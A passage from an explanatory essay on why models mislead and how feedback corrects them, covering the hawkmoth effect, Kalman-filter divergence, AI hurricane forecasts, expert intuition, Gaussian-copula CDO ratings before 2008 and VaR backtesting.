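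Paul Wilmott, a specialist in financial mathematics, complains that modellers in finance do much the same. "When you have to keep recalibrating a model, something is wrong with it," he told Scientific American. He said Newton's law of gravity wouldn't be much of a law if people had to adjust its constant every morning to agree with their bathroom scales.

His rule is too strict for some cases. A parameter can stand for something that really changes, such as the share of borrowers who default, and scientists often reach good predictions by learning from bad ones. What matters is whether the recalibrated model predicts the next observations better than the old one did. To find out, modellers have to keep their original forecasts and a record of past parameter values. (Macroeconomists re-estimating their equations face the same question, and traders can get a good fit to past prices simply by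 trying many strategies and keeping the best.)

### A slightly wrong equation

Every model of a real economy or atmosphere has some structural error. Even when the equations are nearly right, the predictions can be far off. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) constructs an example of this.

In a chaotic system, a tiny difference in the starting state soon makes a large difference to the outcome, which is known as the butterfly effect. Forecasters therefore run a model from many slightly different starting states and use the spread of results to estimate probabilities. Frigg and colleagues asked what happens to those probabilities when the model is also slightly wrong.

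Their system is a pond of fast-breeding fish. The number r is the fish population as a fraction of the most that the pond can hold. A character called the Freshman believes that each week

new r = 4r(1 − r)

but the true rule is

new r = 0.9 × 4r(1 − r) + 0.1 × (16/5) × r(1 − 2r² + r³)

Over one week, the two rules never differ by more than 0.005. When r is 0.853, for example, the Freshman predicts 0.500 and the correct value is 0.495. But small errors in this pond double every week on average, and at that rate an error of 0.005 grows to 0.64 in seven weeks, which is most of the range from 0 to 1.

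Frigg and colleagues ran both rules from the same 1,024 starting points. The two sets of probabilities were similar after two and four weeks, but after eight weeks they hardly overlapped, and the Freshman's equation gave a very low probability to what actually happened. The true rule still gave good probabilities from the same imprecise starting information, so the fault lay in the Freshman's equation. In 2,048 repetitions with other starting points, his eight-week probabilities were close to the correct ones only about a quarter of the time. Almost half the time, they were about as misleading as in the first example.

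Even the four-week forecasts were unsafe to bet on. The Freshman opens a casino that takes bets on the fish population four weeks ahead and sets its odds from his probabilities. Nine gamblers start with £1,000 each, and in every round each stakes a tenth of his money on outcomes whose probabilities fall within a fixed range. They know nothing that the casino doesn't, yet after 2,500 rounds seven of them have at least ten times what they started with. Frigg and colleagues then gave the casino £1 million and tried 2,048 different starting conditions. Most of the casinos went bust after a few rounds, and none lasted beyond 40.

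The casino loses because it sometimes offers very long odds on events that are in fact likely. It stays in business if the Freshman never treats an outcome as less likely than 20%. His odds then no longer correspond to probabilities, since he may give an event 95% and its opposite 20%. But they allow for the chance that his equation is wrong.

Erica Thompson had named this kind of failure the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect.

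### How common is the hawkmoth effect?

Frigg and colleagues argued that the problem is probably widespread among nonlinear models, in which effects are not proportional to causes. Their argument relies on structural stability, which roughly means that a small change to a system's equations changes its possible paths only a little. The mathematician Stephen Smale showed in 1966 that some systems cannot be approximated by any structurally stable one. Frigg and colleagues knew of no rigorous proof that a lack of structural stability must make probabilities wrong, but they wanted anyone who predicts with a nonlinear model to show that it is stable. Thompson and Smith went further in 2019, writing that if a model's structure is slightly wrong, even the best probability forecasts "will be wildly wrong".

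Lukas Nabergall, Alejandro Navas and Eric Winsberg replied in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017) that the mathematics does not support such a general conclusion. A system can lack structural stability without producing large forecast errors, because the definition concerns the overall pattern of paths and does not measure the size of errors over a given period. The definition also requires every sufficiently small change to preserve that pattern, so a system can fail it because of a few unusual changes.

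Without friction, the piece of gum on a thread would swing for ever. Any friction at all eventually stops it, so the frictionless equation is structurally unstable. But if friction shortens each swing by one part in a thousand, the frictionless model is still only about 1% out after ten swings.

Nabergall and his co-authors also think the fish pond is not a typical example. They accept that small differences in structure sometimes have large effects, as in forecasts of Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but they want evidence for each case.

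Frigg and Smith (2022) reject these criticisms in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, but they claim that structural error limits how useful a model's probability forecasts can be only if the model's dynamics are structurally unstable. In *Predicting under Structural Uncertainty*, Bschir and Braunack-Mayer argue that Frigg and colleagues overstate the general problem and underrate the statistical tools for handling doubt about a model, but they agree that climate models face serious limits. Some of the disagreement may also come from the name, which people sometimes use loosely, as *Climate modelling and structural stability* notes.

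Despite the criticism, the fish-pond calculation still shows that a model can be very close to the truth and give badly misleading probabilities, and that running the model from many starting points does not fix this. Running several different models helps less than one might hope. Thompson and Smith point out that a starting state has a finite number of variables to adjust, but the number of possible equations is unlimited, so it is unclear why the spread among a few models should count as a probability distribution.

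Slightly wrong models do not generally fail in this way. Weather models all have structural errors, and they still produce useful forecasts several days ahead. Whether a particular forecast fails depends on whether the error grows large before the date in question. The Freshman could not have worked that out from his equation, which looked almost perfect, but he could have learned it from his casino's losses within 40 rounds.

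## What does constant observation do for a model?

The Freshman's forecasts ran for weeks without anyone counting the fish again. Weather forecasters also work with slightly wrong equations and a chaotic system, but every few hours they correct their models against new measurements, a process called data assimilation.

### Forecast, observe, correct

The state of a weather model is the set of numbers that describe the atmosphere at one moment, such as the temperature and wind at each point of a grid. *Data Assimilation in the Geosciences* (Carrassi, Bocquet and colleagues, 2017) describes a cycle of two steps. In the forecast step, the program runs the model forward from its latest estimate of the state to the time of the next observations. In the analysis step, it moves the forecast state part of the way towards those observations. The next forecast starts from the corrected state.

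For a single number, such as the temperature at an airport, the correction is:

new estimate = forecast + K × (observation − forecast)

K is called the gain and lies between 0 and 1. The Kalman filter, the method from which many others descend, calculates it from the variances of the two sources:

K = forecast variance / (forecast variance + observation variance)

Suppose the model forecasts 20°C with a typical error of 1 degree, and the thermometer reads 22°C with a typical error of 2 degrees. Then K is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, and the new estimate is 20.4°C.

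The observation error of two degrees includes both the thermometer's own error and the difference between the temperature at one spot, which the thermometer measures, and the temperature of a whole grid square, which the number in the model represents. Observations are also scarce. Carrassi and colleagues give typical figures of ten million observations for a model state of a billion numbers, so the model has to carry information from places that have instruments to places that don't.

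*The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) gives an example of a forecast harmed by a gap in the observations. A six-day forecast for 15 February 2014 was badly wrong over Europe. The error was traced back along the path of an atmospheric wave to the tropical eastern Pacific, where there were few wind measurements. In a rerun that kept only this area close to its analysed state, about half the error over Europe disappeared.

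### The arithmetic of drift

Suppose the true value of a quantity starts at zero and rises by 0.1 at every step, while the model treats it as constant. Without observations, the model's estimate remains at zero, and its error after 100 steps is 10. This growing gap between a model's state and the target system is called drift.

Now the program observes the exact value after every step and closes half the gap between that value and its estimate. After the first step the truth is 0.1 and the estimate moves to 0.05. After the second the truth is 0.2 and the estimate moves to 0.125, which leaves an error of 0.075. The error rises until it settles at 0.1, because each step then widens it to 0.2 and each observation halves it again. If the program closes a fraction K of the gap each time, the error settles at 0.1 × (1 − K)/K, which is 1.9 when K is 5%.

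Closing the whole gap would be best if observations were exact, but real observations contain errors, which the program would then copy into its estimate. The last column of the table gives the typical (root-mean-square) long-run error when the observations have random errors with a standard deviation of 1.

| Share of the gap closed | Error with exact observations | Typical error with noisy observations |
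|---|---|---|
| None | 10 after 100 steps, and growing | 10 after 100 steps, and growing |
| 5% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 25% | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.59 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.0 |

A gain of about a quarter works best here. Combining a very bad model with rather poor measurements still gives a better estimate than the measurements alone, and a far better one than the model alone.

The corrections change the model's state but not its equation. Nothing moves under that equation, so a forecast 50 steps ahead will be wrong by about 5 even if it starts from exactly the right value. Frequent observation can therefore make a wrong model useful for short forecasts without making it any better at long ones.

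But the corrections do contain evidence of the fault. Carrassi and colleagues note that when a Kalman filter's assumptions hold, the gaps between observations and forecasts vary randomly over time. In this example, the observations are repeatedly above the forecast. Somebody who kept a list of the gaps would soon suspect the equation, and could add the rate of change to the quantities the program estimates. The program could then work out the 0.1 from the data.

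### When new data stop mattering

So far the gain has stayed fixed, but a Kalman filter recalculates it at every step from an estimate of its own forecast error. The method can fail badly if the program assumes the model is perfect.

With the same rising quantity and the same exact observations, the program could instead assume that each observation has a typical error of 1. It also assumes that the quantity is motionless and that its model is perfect, so no error is added between observations and each new one reduces the program's estimated error. If the program starts with no estimate of the value, its gain is 1 for the first observation, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and 1/100 for the hundredth. Its estimate is then the average of all observations so far.

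After 100 steps, the program's estimate is the average of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 10, which is 5.05. The true value is 10, so the estimate is about 5 too low even though the program received an observation at every step. The last observation was 5 above the forecast but raised the estimate by only 0.05. The program calculates its typical error as 0.1, which would be correct if the quantity had stayed constant.

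Engineers call this filter divergence. *Ensemble-filtered vortex modeling*, a 2020 paper on disturbed air flows, describes it as ending when the gain reaches zero and the program no longer uses its measurements. Carrassi and colleagues point out that a Kalman filter's estimate of its own error depends on the number of observations and the assumed accuracy of the observations and the model, not on the observed values. Even a long run of surprising observations therefore does not increase that estimate.

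A chaotic model offers some protection, because small errors grow between observations and the estimated error grows with them. But weather services usually estimate the error from the spread of a limited number of forecasts, and *Data assimilation for networks of coupled oscillators* (2023) warns that a small set tends to understate it. The usual remedy is covariance inflation, which multiplies the estimated variance by a number slightly above 1 in every cycle. *Recursive Bayesian Filters for Data Assimilation* (2009) explains that this gives new observations more weight. In the example, raising the variance by 10% before each observation keeps the gain at about 9%, and the error settles at 1 instead of growing forever. Modellers can also add a fixed amount of variance to allow for faults in the model. Both methods require them to decide how wrong the model might be, as does the implausibility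 measure for oil reservoirs.

Weather services sometimes treat their models as perfect. One leading method looks for the starting state whose forecast best fits all the observations in a window of time, and Carrassi and colleagues say that the more widely used form of it assumes a perfect model. The assumption does less harm there because the window is short (twelve hours in an illustration by Bauer and colleagues) and a new one follows. If the program in the example averaged only its latest 12 observations, it would be 0.55 behind instead of 5.

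### Forty years of scores

Forecasters also use observations to check how good their forecasts were. Bauer and colleagues wrote in 2015 that skill at forecasting three to ten days ahead had been rising by about one day per decade, so that a six-day forecast was as accurate as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. They could say this because weather services around the world compare forecasts with outcomes every day.

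Checking forecasts was only part of the reason they improved. Bauer and colleagues credit better starting states, the use of many forecasts at once, and better treatment of processes too small for the grid, such as those in clouds. Satellites helped bring forecasts for the Southern Hemisphere, which has few weather stations, almost level with those for the Northern. Daily scores let researchers see which changes worked. Thompson and Smith observe that adding detail can make a model less accurate, but without daily scores it is easy to assume that a more detailed model must be better.

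The scores behind the day-per-decade figure also have a weakness, because they compare each forecast with the later analysis, which is partly a product of a model. This matters little where observations are plentiful, but where they are sparse, the forecast and the analysis may share the same mistake.

Forecasts of a 70% chance of rain can only be judged as a large group. They are reliable if it rains on about 70% of the days they cover. (Psychologists call this calibration, which is different from choosing a model's parameter values.) In the 1970s the meteorologist Allan Murphy and the statistician Robert Winkler found that American forecasters, who had issued probabilities of rain day after day and seen what happened, came close to this standard.

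Such a record also shows where to stop trusting a forecast. Thompson and Smith worked with the START Network, a group of humanitarian organisations that takes 72 hours after an alert to decide whether to release money and how to spend it. For a 2018 heatwave in Pakistan, forecasts were reasonably dependable several days ahead, which left enough time to act. For other hazards, Thompson and Smith expect that the forecast will sometimes contain almost no information. The organisations should then ignore it, even if it is the best available.

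### Forecasting hurricanes with little physics

Most weather models start from the physics of moving air. Since 2025, some of the best hurricane forecasts have come from models that instead learn from past data how one state of the atmosphere follows another. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) describes one trained on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and the records of almost 5,000 storms. On cyclones from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The company estimates that this improvement would normally have taken about a decade.

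The best test of such a model is a storm that had not happened when its developers built it. In 2025 the model helped the US National Hurricane Center predict that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and hit Jamaica. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the model predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would head for the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first predicted it would head for southeastern Louisiana. Isaias came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle.

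A season's scores are stronger evidence than results from two storms, which could be luck. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, the meteorologist Michael Lowry (2026) reports scores for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September 2026. DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths better than every other publicly available model, and beat the Hurricane Center's official forecasts by as much as 30% at five days. It only matched the official forecasts on storms' strength. The best strength forecasts came from a system that combines several models and corrects each one's recent biases as the season goes on.

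Learning from data does not guarantee good forecasts. Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) reports large differences among AI models on that storm. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' AI model predicted storms' paths very well in 2025, but its forecasts of their strength were, in Lowry's words, "absolutely atrocious" and worse than a simple forecast based on past averages. In August 2026 the centre introduced a correction that cut the error to a third when its developers tried it on the 2025 storms. It will take another season or so to know whether the correction works as well on new storms.

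The learned models still depend partly on physics, because they generally train on reanalyses, reconstructions of past weather made by running data assimilation over old observations. The equations of the older models helped fill in the places where nobody had taken a measurement.

DeepMind's model predicts a storm's strength well, even though it works on squares 28 kilometres across, far coarser than forecasters had thought necessary. The company says it is still an open question why the model does so well. Forecasters can rely on it anyway because they see within days whether each forecast was right, which gives them a record of its accuracy. Nobody has such a record for forecasts of the climate in 2100.

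### What makes feedback useful

People who learn from experience depend on feedback in much the same way. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgments are often wrong, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were often right. When they compared their views in 2009, they expected to disagree but mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they conclude that skilled intuition needs an environment with reliable cues to what will happen, and enough opportunity to learn them.

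Fast feedback helps only when there are regularities to learn. A share trader finds out quickly whether a trade has made money, but Kahneman and Klein doubt that public information contains useful clues to how a particular share will do, since the price would already reflect them. Long-term political forecasting is even harder, and they cite a study by Philip Tetlock in which highly educated experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. The atmosphere is chaotic, but over a few days it is regular enough for practice to improve forecasts.

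Even in weather forecasting, skill in one task doesn't always carry over to another. Forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail, which Kahneman and Klein give as an example of "fractionated expertise". The European AI model's skill also differed between a storm's path and its strength. A record for the specific quantity somebody needs is therefore more useful than a good overall record.

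It also matters that people write predictions down before the outcome and make them specific enough to be proved wrong. A hurricane forecast gives a place, a time and a wind speed, and the forecaster can't revise it after landfall. A prediction that "storms may become more dangerous this season" is consistent with almost any season. With enough recorded forecasts, forecasters can tell skill from luck, which they couldn't do from a few successes they happen to remember.

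A bad score must also have consequences. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt that he understood each candidate. By contrast, forecasters lose trust in a hurricane model with a bad record, which gives its developers a strong reason to repair it.

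None of this helps if the cases that people learn from differ from the ones they have to predict. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, call an environment kind if the two sets of cases match, apart from random differences, and wicked if they differ systematically. In their example, a manager hires only applicants who score above 10 on a test. She sees how well the high scorers do their jobs, but however many people she hires this way, she never finds out how the others would have done.

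Chance can make even a kind environment hard to predict, and Hogarth and colleagues point out that predictions there can be worse than in some wicked environments. More cases help with random error, but more misleading cases can make people surer of a mistake, as further observations did for the program that treated its model as perfect. A forecast can also create its own evidence, though not for hurricanes, whose course it doesn't affect. An early 20th-century doctor, for example, "diagnosed" typhoid by feeling patients' tongues with unwashed hands, which infected them.

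Simulations can give people plenty of feedback. In experiments by Hogarth and Soyer, people watched a simulation produce one outcome after another and then answered probability questions that people usually get wrong. Their answers were quite accurate, and they were confident in them. But they had learned only how the simulation behaves, so staff who practised on the bank's first program would learn nothing about bad years.

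## Why were the models behind mortgage securities believed until 2007?

In 2007 and 2008, banks and investors lost hundreds of billions of dollars on mortgage securities that rating agencies had judged almost risk-free. The agencies, chiefly Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, grade debts by the risk that they will go unpaid, from AAA for the safest down through AA, A, BBB and lower grades. To grade these securities, they simulated defaults on large pools of debts. As with the bank's 100 loans, the results depended on how likely the agencies assumed the debts were to default together, and for years no observation forced anyone to correct that assumption.

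### Safe slices from risky bonds

The worst losses came from collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pools loans or bonds and divides the income among investors, who buy slices called tranches. The lowest tranche takes losses first, and the next loses nothing until the lowest is worthless.

*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains the effect of pooling and slicing with two bonds. Each bond has a 10% chance of paying nothing and otherwise pays $1. A bank pools them and sells two $1 slices. The senior slice fails only if both bonds default, and the junior slice fails if either does. If the defaults are independent, the senior slice has a 1% chance of failing and the junior slice 19%. The two chances still add up to 20%, so the total risk is unchanged, but nearly all of it is now in the junior slice.

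The bank can then repeat the process by pooling the unwanted junior slices from two such pairs and selling two new slices. The new senior slice fails only if both junior slices fail, which has a probability of 0.19 × 0.19, or 3.6%. It looks much safer than the original bonds, even though it is made entirely from junior slices. But if the bonds always defaulted together, every slice would have the same 10% chance of failing as the bonds.

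Banks packaged mortgages in two layers. In the first, a bank pooled thousands of home loans and sold slices of the pool as mortgage-backed securities. About four-fifths of a typical security based on subprime loans (loans to people with poor credit records) was rated AAA, according to *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011). The slices near the bottom, usually rated BBB, were harder to sell. In the second layer, banks bought BBB slices of many securities, pooled them into a collateralized debt obligation (CDO), and obtained AAA ratings for most of the CDO too.

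### The Gaussian copula

To grade a slice, an agency needs the probability of many defaults at once. S&P began calculating it with a Gaussian copula in 2001, and Fitch and Moody's followed by 2004. A copula is a function that joins separate probabilities into a joint one. This one gives every debt in the pool a random score, X, and counts the debt as defaulting if its score falls below a cut-off. For a debt with a 10% chance of default the cut-off is −1.28, because a tenth of the values on a standard bell curve lie below that. The score has two parts:

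X = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Z

M is a random number shared by the whole pool, which people often interpret as the state of the economy. Z is a separate random number for each debt and represents that debt's own luck. ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two debts' scores. If ρ is 0, only Z affects the score, and if ρ is 1, debts with the same cut-off either all default or all survive.

For the senior slice of the two-bond pool, the formula gives these results:

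| ρ | Chance that each bond defaults | Chance that the senior slice fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.0% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 3.2% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 5.6% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

The middle column never changes, so an agency cannot infer ρ from a correct estimate of the average default rate. S&P set ρ at 0.3 for two securities backed by the same type of loan.

### How small errors grow

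Coval and his co-authors used a simplified version of this model to test how much an agency's mistakes would matter. They simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and investors recovered half the value of any bond that did. The correlation was 20% within a pool and zero between pools. In each pool, the junior slice absorbed losses up to 6% of the total, the middle slice absorbed the next 6%, and the senior slice took the rest. They then pooled the 40 middle slices and divided the new pool at the same points.

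With these values, the senior slice of an ordinary CDO earned a AAA rating, as did the middle and senior slices of the re-pooled one. The table, which omits pluses and minuses, shows what happened to those ratings when one assumption was wrong.

| What was really true | Ordinary CDO, senior slice | Re-pooled CDO, middle slice | Re-pooled CDO, senior slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | AAA | AAA | AAA |
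| Default probability 7.5% | AAA | BBB | AAA |
| Default probability 10% | A | below the scale | AAA |
| Default probability 12.5% | BBB | below the scale | B |
| Correlation 40% | A | B | AAA |
| Correlation 60% | BBB | C | AAA |

If the default probability were 7.5% instead of 5%, the bonds would stay in the BB range, but the middle slice of the re-pooled CDO would fall from AAA to BBB. At 10%, that slice would lose half its expected payments, while the senior slice of an ordinary CDO would lose only 0.01%. The ordinary senior slice would still drop to an A rating, because the top grades differ so little in default risk. In the historical figures that Fitch used, 0.19% of AAA corporate bonds defaulted within ten years.

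The senior slice of the re-pooled CDO looks safe in most rows only because Coval and colleagues treated the 40 pools as independent. Pools of home loans in a single country are unlikely to be independent if house prices fall nationwide.

Their correlations also seem to be on a different scale from ρ. With ρ at 0.20, the formula gives the junior slice an 85% chance of some loss. They report 97.5%, which matches a ρ of 0.04, the square of 0.20. Their correlation of 60% would then correspond to a ρ of 0.36, not far above the 0.3 that S&P used.

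### Predicted and actual defaults

MacKenzie compares the default probabilities that S&P's CDO software used in June 2006 with what happened to subprime mortgage-backed securities issued from 2005 to 2007. Slices of these securities went into the CDOs.

| Rating | Assumed chance of default within three years | Share in default by July 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.2% |
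| A | 0.088% | 29% |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56% |
| BBB− | 0.881% | 67% |

The periods don't match exactly, since some of the securities were four years old by then and others only two, but this mismatch cannot explain an error by a factor of more than 300 for A-rated securities.

The copula shows how surprising the BBB figure should have been. In a large pool of identical securities, each with a 0.488% chance of default, the probability that 56% or more default is about 1 in 2.7 million if the correlation ρ is 0.3, and about 1 in 660 if ρ is 0.8. A wrong correlation could therefore account for much of the surprise even if 0.488% was a fair long-run average. We can't tell from one disaster whether the correlation or the default probability was further off, just as we could not identify the economist's equation from one fall in house prices.

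The AAA slices of the first layer mostly survived, but the CDOs built from the BBB slices did not. By 2009, about 30% of such CDOs issued in 2005 and over 80% of those issued in 2007 had hit the default triggers in their contracts.

*The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) counts downgrades, which affected far more securities than defaults did. Moody's downgraded 36,346 slices of pooled debt in 2007 and the first nine months of 2008, and nearly a third of them had been AAA. The average downgrade in 2008 was 5.6 steps on the rating scale, compared with 1.8 for corporate bonds in 2002, a bad year for companies. By early 2009, financial institutions had written off $218 billion on CDOs made of mortgage and similar securities, 42% of all their losses in the crisis.

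At least one mistake was a simple bug. In May 2008, Moody's acknowledged that a coding error in one of its models had led it to give AAA ratings to billions of dollars of securities. Verification should catch an error like that, but it would not catch a bad choice of the correlation ρ.

### No bad year in the data

House prices in the United States had not fallen sharply nationwide since the Great Depression of the 1930s. They had sometimes fallen sharply in one region, so lenders spread their pools across the country, and the agencies penalised pools that were too concentrated. Large-scale subprime lending began only in the 1990s, and all the data on it came from years of rising prices.

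That record seemed to include a successful test. In 2000 the share of subprime borrowers behind on their payments doubled in six months, and it stayed high for two years, but most investors in the securities lost nothing. House prices were still rising, so borrowers in trouble could sell, and lenders who repossessed a house recovered most of their money. CDOs of company debt did badly in the same downturn. Many investors concluded from this experience that mortgages were safer, although it had not included a fall in house prices. Sales of CDOs made from mortgage and similar securities more than doubled in 2001.

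In the same data, a correlation (ρ) of 0.3 looked cautious. One estimate, based on losses in pairs of American mortgage pools from 1995 to 2002, was 0.06. A former insider told MacKenzie that S&P had tried to estimate the correlation between mortgage securities but had too few defaults to get a stable answer. S&P instead reused the 0.3 from its model of companies in the same industry, which it had chosen partly so that its new software would agree with its old method. Moody's used similar values. Another interviewee said that 0.5 would have made CDOs of BBB slices unprofitable to build.

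Some people at the agencies knew how much depended on house prices. Robert Rodriguez, head of the investment firm First Pacific Advisors, described a conference call with Fitch on 22 March 2007. By his account, Fitch's staff said that their model relied on borrowers' credit scores and on house prices rising by a few per cent a year, as they had for 50 years. When his colleague asked what would happen if prices stayed flat for a long time, they said the model would start to break down. They said that if prices fell by 1% or 2% a year, it would break down completely, and the damage might reach the AA or AAA slices.

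Coval and colleagues take the story from a speech that Rodriguez gave that June, so it is one investor's account of what Fitch said. But he gave it before most of the losses, so hindsight is less likely to have shaped it. If it is accurate, Fitch's staff had a good idea of where their model would fail and were still confident in the ratings. Coval and colleagues present the call as evidence that Fitch ignored the possibility of falling prices, but the quick answers suggest that somebody had thought about it.

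### Two layers, two teams

S&P's mortgage analysts did allow for a catastrophe, giving a slice a AAA rating only if it could survive defaults on the scale of the Great Depression. For a pool of risky subprime loans, that might mean 40% of the borrowers defaulting. The AAA slices of the first layer had therefore been designed to withstand something like what happened, which helps explain why so few of them defaulted.

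A separate team rated the CDOs, and the other two agencies divided the work in the same way. The CDO analysts took each BBB rating from their colleagues, converted it into a small probability of default, and put that into the copula without examining the home loans. MacKenzie argues that if the analysts had applied the Depression scenario to the underlying loans, most of the BBB slices would probably have stopped paying, and a CDO made of them could not have had large AAA slices.

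The split also led the agencies to count the benefit of diversification twice. Pooling thousands of home loans from many states removes most of the risk that comes from individual borrowers' bad luck, and the mortgage team had already accounted for that reduction. The remaining risk was mainly that something would hurt borrowers everywhere, and pooling the slices again does little to reduce it. But the CDO team's model treated a hundred BBB slices much like bonds from a hundred different companies.

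In about 2006, a few CDO specialists at one agency became curious and simulated losses on the underlying pools of mortgages, recording which BBB slices failed together. They found a correlation between slices of around 0.8, not 0.3. They never wrote up the work because they knew the method was crude and because rating CDOs of mortgage securities was not their job (it "wasn't 'under our watch'", one of them said).

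MacKenzie's further evidence that the division of work mattered comes from CDOs made of slices of other CDOs, which held company debt. One team rated both layers, and its analysts examined the underlying companies. Their ratings made such CDOs less profitable to build, and the market stayed comparatively small.

The CDOs also displaced investors who had been checking the loans. Before buying BBB slices, these investors used to study the records of individual mortgages, sometimes for a week, and could demand changes to the pool. By 2006, CDOs were buying about 90% of new BBB slices. Their managers earned fees for completing deals, which required buying enough slices to fill each CDO's pool.

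### Who paid for the ratings

The banks that created the securities paid the agencies to rate them, and could take their business to whichever agency gave the highest ratings. In 2006, Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from pooled securities, more than from corporate bonds. In the agencies' emails, American regulators found an analyst who wrote of one deal that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it", while complaining that her firm's model missed half the deal's risk.

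Benmelech and Dlugosz looked for signs that issuers had shopped around for ratings. Among AAA slices, those rated by only one agency were 13.8 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than those rated by two, after allowing for the type of security and when it was issued. This fits the suspicion that some issuers used only the most favourable rating. But more than 80% of all the slices in the sample had two or three ratings, so most of the failures were among securities that more than one agency had approved. The agencies may still have been at fault, since two of them can both relax their standards to keep a customer.

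In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012), John Griffin and Dragon Tang examined 916 CDOs and found that the AAA slices were often larger than a leading rating agency's own model implied. These upward adjustments tended to be largest where the model allowed the smallest AAA slices, and CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. In these cases the agency's staff had overruled the model in the issuers' favor, which a better copula would not have prevented.

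Banks also learned to start from the rating they wanted and choose assets that would get it. S&P let them download its CDO software, and *A device for being able to book P&L* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) cites two people who said they had used optimisation programs to find the highest-yielding pools that would still produce large AAA slices. High yields usually mean that other investors see a high risk, so such a search tends to pick the securities whose risk the agency's model most understates.

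MacKenzie nevertheless found no clear evidence that the agencies had seen the danger in these CDOs and ignored it for fees. He thinks routine explains more, because analysts saved a great deal of work by extending a familiar method to a new product. His agency interviewees were mainly CDO specialists, so he has less to say about what the mortgage analysts knew. The two explanations are compatible, since fees gave the agencies little reason to look for faults in a profitable routine. Griffin and Tang's results are also hard to explain by routine alone.

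### What the bankers knew

The specialists who ran Gaussian copulas inside banks knew the models were flawed. MacKenzie and Spears interviewed several before the crisis, and the five who gave an opinion of the model all pointed out the same fault. They could calculate the ρ implied by the market price of each slice of a CDO. If the model was right, every slice should have implied the same ρ, but the top slice always needed a higher value than the middle ones. No single ρ fit every slice, just as no single value of g fits every height in the basketball problem. The bankers kept using the model, with a different ρ for each slice.

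The banks kept using the model even after May 2005, when S&P downgraded General Motors and Ford to junk and CDO prices moved so sharply that on some days no value of the model's correlation parameter, ρ, could reproduce them.

Banks had practical reasons to use the copula. A CDO deal brought in money over five to ten years, but traders wanted the whole profit to count towards that year's bonus. Auditors generally allowed this only if the bank valued the deal with the model everyone else used. Asked in January 2007 what such a model was for, one modeller called it "a device for being able to book P&L" (profit and loss). Risk managers also used the copula to check whether traders had offset their risks properly. A trader with a better model could appear to lose money for years, because everyone else would still be setting prices with the copula.

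These specialists worked mainly on CDOs of company debt, where the losses were large but did not threaten the banks' survival. Most banks did much less modelling of mortgage CDOs and relied on the agencies' ratings. In 2009, MacKenzie asked a senior figure at a firm that managed such CDOs which correlation model it had used, and got a blank stare; the firm had never had one of its own. MacKenzie and Spears show that experts can keep using a model they distrust, but the people who lost most on mortgages had often not looked at the model.

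A group of traders at Morgan Stanley did expect subprime borrowers to default. They bought insurance against losses on $2 billion of BBB mortgage slices, which was a good bet. To cover the premiums, they sold insurance on at least $16 billion of AAA slices of CDOs made up largely of similar BBB mortgage slices. If many of those BBB slices failed together, the AAA slices would fail too. The position lost $9 billion, and MacKenzie says that a trader in company-debt CDOs elsewhere in the bank would have seen the problem immediately.

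Until January 2006, no public price showed what traders thought of subprime securities. Traders could then use a new index, the ABX, to bet openly for or against standard sets of mortgage slices. The index fell sharply in early 2007, but in July the banks UBS and Mizuho still bought large amounts of Morgan Stanley's AAA position at close to full value. Within days nobody would pay that much, and when Morgan Stanley finally sold part of the rest, it received 7 cents on the dollar.

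## How can a wrong financial model pass its tests for years?

Almost nothing tested the mortgage ratings until house prices fell. Banks can test the models behind their trading far more often, because shares, bonds and currencies have new prices every day. A wrong model can still pass these tests for years, because a year of daily results contains very few of the losses that matter most.

The most common of these models estimates value at risk (VaR), the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only 1% of days. If a bank's VaR for one day is $50 million, it should lose more than that on two or three of the 250 trading days in a year. A day with a larger loss is a breach. Some banks use 5% instead of 1%, so they should have about 13 breaches a year.

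Many banks calculate VaR by historical simulation. For example, a program might apply the price changes from each of the last 500 days to the bank's present holdings. VaR is then roughly the fifth-largest loss. The method uses no equation for how prices move, but it assumes that tomorrow will be like a day picked at random from the past two years.

### What 250 days can show

The standard test of a VaR model comes from the Basel Committee, which drafts rules that national bank regulators then adopt. Under its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), supervisors count the breaches in the latest 250 trading days. Up to four put the model in the green zone, with no penalty. Five to nine put it in the yellow zone, where the bank normally has to hold more capital (its own money, which absorbs losses) unless it can show that the model is sound. Ten or more put it in the red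 zone, where the increase is almost automatic. Under the 1996 rules, a bank needed capital of at least three times its ten-day VaR, and a red result raised the multiple to four.

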